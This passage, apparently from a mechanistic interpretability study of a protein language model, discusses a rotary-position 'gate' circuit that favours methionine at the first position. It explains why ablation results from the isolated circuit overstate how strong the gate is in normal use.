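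The gate also has no visible effect when RoPE alone is removed from the full model, where neither percentage changes. Other circuits favour different amino acids at internal positions and outweigh the preference for methionine. Isolating the circuit removes this competition, but it also puts the remaining components in conditions that didn't occur in training, so the 41% and 100% don't show how strong the gate is in normal use. The experiment that gave thirteen heads the rotation of the first position is better evidence that the gate matters in normal use, because it left the rest of the model in place.
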